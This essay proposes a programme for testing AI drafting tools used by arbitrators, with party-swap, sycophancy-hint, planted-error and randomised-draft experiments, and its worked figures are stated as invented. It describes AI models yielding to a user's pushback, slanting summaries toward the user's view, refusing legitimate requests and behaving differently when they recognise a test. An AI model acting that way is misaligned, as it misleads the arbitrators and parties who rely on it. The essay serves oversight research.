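A supplier can promise that its assistant defers to the arbitrator, but an arbitrator who tries it on one file is unlikely to find out whether it does. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer has been trained and that the system has a stop button. Or researchers can have people oversee the system and count how many bad outputs they catch. A checklist takes little effort, but a system can satisfy it without anyone overseeing it effectively. Experiments need specialists and time, and their results may not carry over to other settings.

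A checklist can establish that an arbitration tool keeps a log or that the arbitrator can turn drafting off, but testing deference requires experiments because it is a matter of behaviour. In a workable programme, testers would first run the tool by itself on many files, which needs little more than computing time, and then study arbitrators using it on mock or closed cases. The programme is a proposal and its worked numbers are invented, but several of the tests adapt published methods.

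### Swapping the parties

In the simplest party-swap test, the tester gives the tool the same file twice, once with the claimant's brief first and once with the respondent's, and asks each time who should win. Suppose the tester does this with 400 files and the winner changes in 36. In each of those 36 files, the tool has either picked the party presented first both times or picked the party presented second both times. If position made no difference, about 18 files should fall each way. Suppose that in 27 of them the party presented first won both times. The tester divides the excess over 18 by the standard deviation that chance would produce:

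*z* = (27 − 18) / √(36 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 9 / 3 = 3

A tool with no preference for either position would give a split at least this uneven only about once in 250 tests. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) applies the same logic to models that compare two answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which would rarely happen by chance. GPT-4.1-mini favoured it on 17 of 29, a result that could easily be due to chance.

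The preference in the 400 files is real but modest. A claimant would win 4.5 percentage points more often if its brief came first than if it came second ((27 − 9) / 400).

Some of the 36 changes may have nothing to do with the order of the briefs, because a language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester also has to run each file twice without swapping anything. If the winner changes in 34 of the 400 files on these unswapped repeats, most of the 36 changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. The 27-to-9 split would still show a slight preference for the first party, since random changes should divide evenly. If the winner changes in only four files, nearly all the changes come from the order of the briefs. An inconsistent tool might improve if it answered each question several times and reported the majority view, but this would not help a tool that reliably follows the order.

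Suttle and Lillis ran this kind of test on their split appeals with 20 model set-ups, and reversing the order of the parties and arguments changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials. They estimated noise from how consistently each model decided the cases without seeing any arguments. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt was different, but the gap between the noise estimate and the effect of reversing the order was often too large for the change of prompt to explain. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time without arguments, so two of its runs should disagree at most about 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), but reversing the order changed 18% of its results.

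Their results also show why a tester should not report *z* alone. With GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting, changing the order of the parties changed 58% of the results, yet the party presented first won 51% of the time overall. The model was either close to guessing or favouring the first party in some cases and the second in others. A balanced average can therefore hide cases that a party lost because of where its brief came in the file.

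Names and roles are harder to swap than order. To turn a Korean seller into a Brazilian one, the tester has to edit letterheads, addresses and signatures, and one overlooked "Seoul" can make the file inconsistent. The tester should also change one feature at a time, or they won't know whether the tool responded to nationality or to position. Padding one brief with repetition would test whether the tool prefers longer briefs.

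Counting reversals is more complicated when a tool can call a case evenly balanced. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models that had to choose a winner picked the same position in both orders, and so changed their winner, in 24% to 53% of pairs. When ties were allowed, the paper counted full reversals separately from pairs in which a model declared a tie in only one order. It also reported how often a model named the same winner both times. An arbitration test needs that last figure because a tool could avoid every reversal by calling every case a tie.

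A test that finds no significant bias does not show that a tool is neutral. If a test of only 40 files found four changes, three of them towards the first party, *z* would be only 1, even though the measured preference would be five points, slightly larger than before. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by setting a limit for the difference between groups. They replaced the defendants' names in 155 debt cases with names that people associate with different races and genders, and showed that the tool's average accuracy differed between groups by less than two percentage points.

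An institution could set the same limit for the party swap. In the 400-file example, the 95% interval for the 4.5-point preference runs from about 1.6 to 7.4 points, so the tool would fail. If the winner changed in the same share of files, even a tool with no measured preference would have to be tested on about 865 files to pass. That is a lot of files for an arbitral institution, though testers could make several versions of each.

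### Hints and pushback

The sycophancy tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) include checks on whether a model changes its answer when the user objects, agrees with opinions the user has just expressed, or flatters the user's self-image. To test an arbitration tool, a tester could run each case file three times, once with no hint of the arbitrator's view, once with a hint that the arbitrator leans towards the claimant, and once with a hint that the arbitrator leans towards the respondent. Suppose that in 200 files the tool favours the claimant 104 times without a hint, 130 times after a hint for the claimant and 82 times after a hint for the respondent. Changing the hint from the respondent to the claimant would then raise the share of files favouring the claimant by 24 percentage points ((130 − 82) / 200), although the hint contains no argument for either side.

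A tool that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, but it would be a bad assistant. *FIGS* (2026), a set of rules for scoring sycophancy over a whole conversation, therefore requires a model to keep a supported position when the user merely insists, becomes upset or appeals to status, and to revise it when new facts or reasoning justify a change. In the refrigeration case, the tester could add a version in which the arbitrator points to a clause requiring notice by registered post. A tool that still treated the e-mail as valid notice without addressing the clause would fail.

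*FIGS* also penalises a model that calls a user's draft good and buries a serious objection among minor edits. Testers should apply the same rule to warnings about an arbitrator's mistakes, since a busy arbitrator may read only the first line.

Some hints should come after the tool has given an answer, because a test that puts them all in the opening question can't show how the tool responds when a user disputes its answer. In a further experiment, Suttle and Lillis gave models an argument against their original decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw the argument without its earlier answer, but in 55% when the same argument came as the user's reply to that answer. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 17% to 11% between the same two conditions.

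Sycophancy can also affect a summary without changing any stated conclusion. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, models adopted the client's version of events and then found law to support it. The researchers could detect this by comparing that version with the court record, and a tester with the full arbitration file could do the same.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, measure a summary's slant as the share of one side's favourable facts it includes minus the share of that side's unfavourable facts it includes. Suppose the refrigeration file contains 20 facts that help the buyer and 20 that hurt it. A summary with 15 helpful facts and 12 harmful ones would score 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. If the score fell to −0.15 after the arbitrator typed that the notice looked late, the hint would have tilted the summary by 0.30 towards the seller.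 Repeated summaries without a hint would show how much of this shift is noise.

Cho and colleagues had models summarise 200 Swiss judgments for readers in different legal roles, and the summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the instructions called for balance. The study's score is useful for the hint test, but it treats every fact as equally important and ignores wording. It would give the technician's visit the same weight as an invoice number, and would not reflect the effect of calling one letter the "formal" notice. People should therefore read a sample of the summaries too.

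### Drafts after an overruling

To test what the tool does after the arbitrator overrules it, the tester needs two sets of drafts based on the same outlines. For one set, the tool first produces an argument for the opposite result, which the arbitrator rejects. For the other, the tool receives the outline in a new session with no earlier discussion. Experienced arbitrators then read the drafts in random order, without knowing which set each came from, and judge whether the reasons favour the chosen result or the rejected one.

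Suppose 18 of 60 drafts written after an overruling still favour the rejected result, compared with six of 60 in the other set. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 34, so the tool's drafts are probably still slanted towards the result it recommended.

A tool might also slant both sets in the same way, because its output can be biased toward a result even when it hasn't stated a preference. Comparing the sets with drafts that a human lawyer wrote from the same outlines would help to reveal this. The tester should choose disputes in which either result is defensible, since even a faithful draft of a bad decision will read badly.

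Readers also need a list of the losing side's best evidence so they can check that each draft addresses it. Otherwise, a tool could do well on the test by leaving out the technician's visit.

### Requests for a decision and the use log

Testers could use pairs of similar requests to check whether the tool leaves the judgment to the arbitrator. If the arbitrator asks for the best arguments against the seller's reading of the notice clause, the tool should help. If the arbitrator asks which reading is right but hasn't yet recorded a view, the tool should wait until they have before answering. Some requests should ask for the judgment less directly. For example, the arbitrator might say "write the section on notice" without indicating who wins, or ask for the weaknesses of both sides and then tell the tool to finish the paragraph.

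The tester would count the requests a tool wrongly answers separately from those it wrongly refuses. Suppose a tool answers only five of 100 requests it should refuse, but refuses 40 of 100 it should fulfil. It looks safe on the first count, but arbitrators would soon switch to a general chatbot. The tester should publish the categories of request but keep the exact wording secret, so that a supplier cannot train the tool to recognise the test requests.

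To check that the log is complete, a tester could work through a script of 50 actions while a separate program records the screen. The script should include an unreadable scan, a failed search, an abandoned draft and several requests for the tool's view. A log that contains 47 of the actions is 94% complete, but it would be nearly worthless if the three missing entries were requests to name a winner. The tester should also alter an entry in the sealed record and confirm that its fingerprint no longer matches. No test of the log can detect an arbitrator's use of another chatbot.

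### Planted errors

Testing arbitrators together with the tool requires mock or closed cases. In a live case, a planted error could cost a party its claim.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a method for testing AI's judgment in science. The tester works out the correct answer independently, keeps a verified copy, makes one known change, and compares a neutral condition with one that explicitly asks for an audit. A similar design could test arbitrators. In the refrigeration case, the tester could change the date of the e-mail from 9 March to 19 March, which is after the deadline, in an otherwise correct summary. The tester would then give arbitrators the altered summary, asking some to decide the case and others to audit the summary.

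If 80% of the auditors found the wrong date but only 35% of the deciders did, most arbitrators would be able to find the error but would not be looking for it when deciding. Requiring them to open the e-mail before they decide would probably help more than a lecture on how AI makes mistakes.

Some of the errors should be omissions. *From Process to Evidence* explains that a document does not show what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. A summary that leaves out the technician's visit would therefore be a harder test than one with a wrong date. The same paper measures appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. An arbitrator who distrusts everything will do well on the second rate but will save no time by using the tool.

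The test also needs a group that works without the tool, because arbitrators can misread a date on their own. Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. In their trial with 66 law students, the tool raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by about a quarter. Assisted students caught most of the tool's mistakes but followed some. The tool made few mistakes, so there was little over-reliance to count. Planting errors solves that problem. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so it would be better to copy errors from the tool's past work.

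### Randomised drafts

The most direct test of delegation measures how a draft award affects the arbitrator's decision. Each arbitrator receives the same file and a draft award, randomly assigned to favor either the claimant or the respondent. They can sign the draft, edit it or write their own.

Suppose 72 of 100 arbitrators find for the claimant after a pro-claimant draft, and 41 of 100 do so after a pro-respondent draft. The draft effect is 31 percentage points. The 95% interval is

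0.31 ± 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 0.31 ± 0.13,

or about 18 to 44 points.

All 200 arbitrators might sincerely report that they decided independently, but each saw only one draft, so none can know what they would have decided after reading the other. Random assignment makes the two groups similar in everything except the draft, and chance is very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

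If no arbitrator reacts against a draft by choosing the opposite result, the figures imply that about 41% would find for the claimant with either draft, 28% for the respondent with either, and the remaining 31% for whichever side the draft favoured. The test cannot identify which arbitrators are in the last group, so a losing party could not use it to prove that a particular arbitrator had delegated the decision.

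A third group should decide without a draft. If 55 of 100 in that group find for the claimant, the pro-claimant draft added 17 points and the pro-respondent draft took away 14. If 70 do, nearly all the effect comes from the pro-respondent draft, and the tester should check whether that draft was simply better written. Comparing how long the groups take would also show how much time the drafts save, which an institution would want to compare with the size of the effect.

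An arbitrator who checks a draft's analysis of the notice clause against the contract and is persuaded by it has exercised judgment. If one draft were better argued than the other, the experiment would partly measure the quality of the arguments. The two drafts therefore have to be equally defensible. A separate panel of arbitrators could compare them without knowing the purpose of the test, and the testers could revise them until the panel had no clear preference.

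The tester can also put every argument from both drafts into the parties' briefs, which all the arbitrators receive, so that neither draft contains anything new. The remaining effect would come from emphasis, fluent writing and the work of replacing a finished text. A large draft effect would be strong evidence of delegation but not proof, because part of it could be legitimate: a clear draft may help an arbitrator see the force of an argument that was badly explained in a brief.

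The same experiment could compare ways of using the tool. Some arbitrators could record a view before seeing the draft, and others could receive a list of issues instead of a full text. Researchers could also tell some arbitrators that a tribunal secretary had written the draft. If the effect among them were still 31 points, banning AI drafts while allowing secretaries' drafts would not solve the problem.

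### Threats to the results

Recruiting 300 arbitrators for the three groups would be difficult. Franck and colleagues found arbitrators willing to take part in experiments, which showed that they were prone to anchoring and framing. Mehmood and colleagues ran a much larger preregistered trial, but they had the support of Pakistan's judiciary. Few specialist fields have hundreds of arbitrators, but with only 15 people per draft, the interval around a 31-point effect would run from about −3 to 65, too wide to distinguish no effect from a very large one.

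Each arbitrator could decide eight files, with the direction of the draft chosen at random for each one. Comparing each arbitrator's own decisions also helps because individuals differ so much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation among judges even though courts assigned the cases at random. They also report that judges occasionally commit the gambler's fallacy, leaning one way because their previous decisions went the other, so the order of the files should be random too.

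*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* models a judge who becomes more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations as more cases come with one. If arbitrators behave this way, an experiment with a draft in every file would overstate the effect of drafts on a tribunal that uses them only occasionally. The share of files with drafts should therefore be close to what the institution expects in practice.

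A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A test that uses long, untidy files should be harder to recognise than a five-paragraph puzzle. Testers could also compare the results with logs from real cases, if the tribunals and parties agreed.

Arbitrators also recognise tests, and may check more carefully than usual during one. The Quinn Emanuel article on the AAA's AI Arbitrator makes a similar point in response to the worry about rubber-stamping. Its author expects arbitrators to be "extra vigilant" because they are part of an important experiment. That could well be true of the first few awards, but it doesn't assure us that arbitrators will still be as vigilant by the five-hundredth.

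The swap, hint and draft tests don't require an agreed right answer, because they measure whether an irrelevant change alters the result. The cases do have to be balanced, since a hopeless claim will fail whatever the draft recommends. Radharapu and colleagues had human answers for some of their questions, and generally kept those on which no more than 70% of people agreed. An institution could have ten arbitrators decide each file without help and keep the file if no more than seven agreed. That would work fairly well, though a file on which 85% of all arbitrators would agree would still be kept about 18% of the time.

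Confidentiality makes closed files hard to obtain. Published cases are a poor substitute because a model may have been trained on them and their outcomes, as Posner and Saran warn. When a case ends, an institution could ask the parties for permission to use the file and remove identifying details. *From Process to Evidence* calls for "test harnesses", software that would let legal institutions evaluate tools on their own private data. The files could then stay with the institution, which would publish only the counts.

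Test results can also stop applying when the supplier updates the model. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment on 99 real disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. Moving from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 changed 11 outcomes, ten of them in the company's favour, and raised the company's success rate from 86% to 95%. The authors, who hold posts at the dispute resolution platform Kleros, do not report rerunning the disputes on the same model, so some changes could be random. But random changes should go both ways, and chance would produce a split as uneven as ten to one only about once in 85 tests. The newer version applied the burden of proof more strictly, which may be an improvement, but results for the old version still no longer described the product.

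### Who should run the tests

An arbitrator reviewing one award at a time could not find a 4.5-point preference for the first party. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors the system across many tasks and can redesign it. The arbitrator can provide real-time oversight, but systemic oversight needs an organisation with access to many files and some power over the supplier.

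Suppliers should run the tests of the tool alone before every release, because they can fix any faults they find. But they also want the tool to pass, so an arbitral institution should repeat the tests on files the supplier has never seen. Universities are better placed to run the experiments on arbitrators. The researchers should register their plans in advance and have the right to publish unfavourable results, especially if the arbitral institution sells the tool.

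An institution that approves a tool should specify the version and the task. *From Process to Evidence* describes how New York's court system approves AI products as technologically safe without deciding whether they suit any particular task. An arbitrator could easily misread a similar list of approved products as permission to draft reasons with a translation tool.

Most of these tests have no natural pass mark, so institutions would have to choose one for each and explain the choice. Some possible starting points follow.

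| Test | Possible pass mark | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Party swap | Preference within two points, and few more changes than on unswapped repeats | Run both orders and show any disagreement |
| Hint | Little movement after a bare hint, and a change of view after decisive evidence | Hide the arbitrator's leaning from the tool |
| Overruling | No more slant than in a lawyer's drafts from the same outlines | Turn drafting off |
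| Delegation line | Separate limits for wrong answers and wrong refusals | Restrict the tool to search and summaries |
| Use log | Every request for a view or for reasons appears | No use on the merits until the supplier fixes it |
| Planted errors | Correct output helps more than wrong output harms, at the tool's real error rate | Require arbitrators to open the key documents |
| Draft effect | No larger than for a human secretary's draft | Require the arbitrator's outline first |

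Comparing an AI system's draft with a secretary's is more realistic than requiring that it have no influence, since any competent draft will probably have some. But if secretaries' drafts turn out to sway arbitrators heavily, the comparison sets a low standard, and an institution might want to change its rules for both kinds of draft.

A pass would apply only to the version, task and type of case tested. It would help an arbitrator choose a product, but it could not show that the arbitrator had used the product properly in a particular dispute. An institution with a small budget could start with the party swap and the use log, which need no volunteers, and run the draft experiment before letting a tool write reasons.
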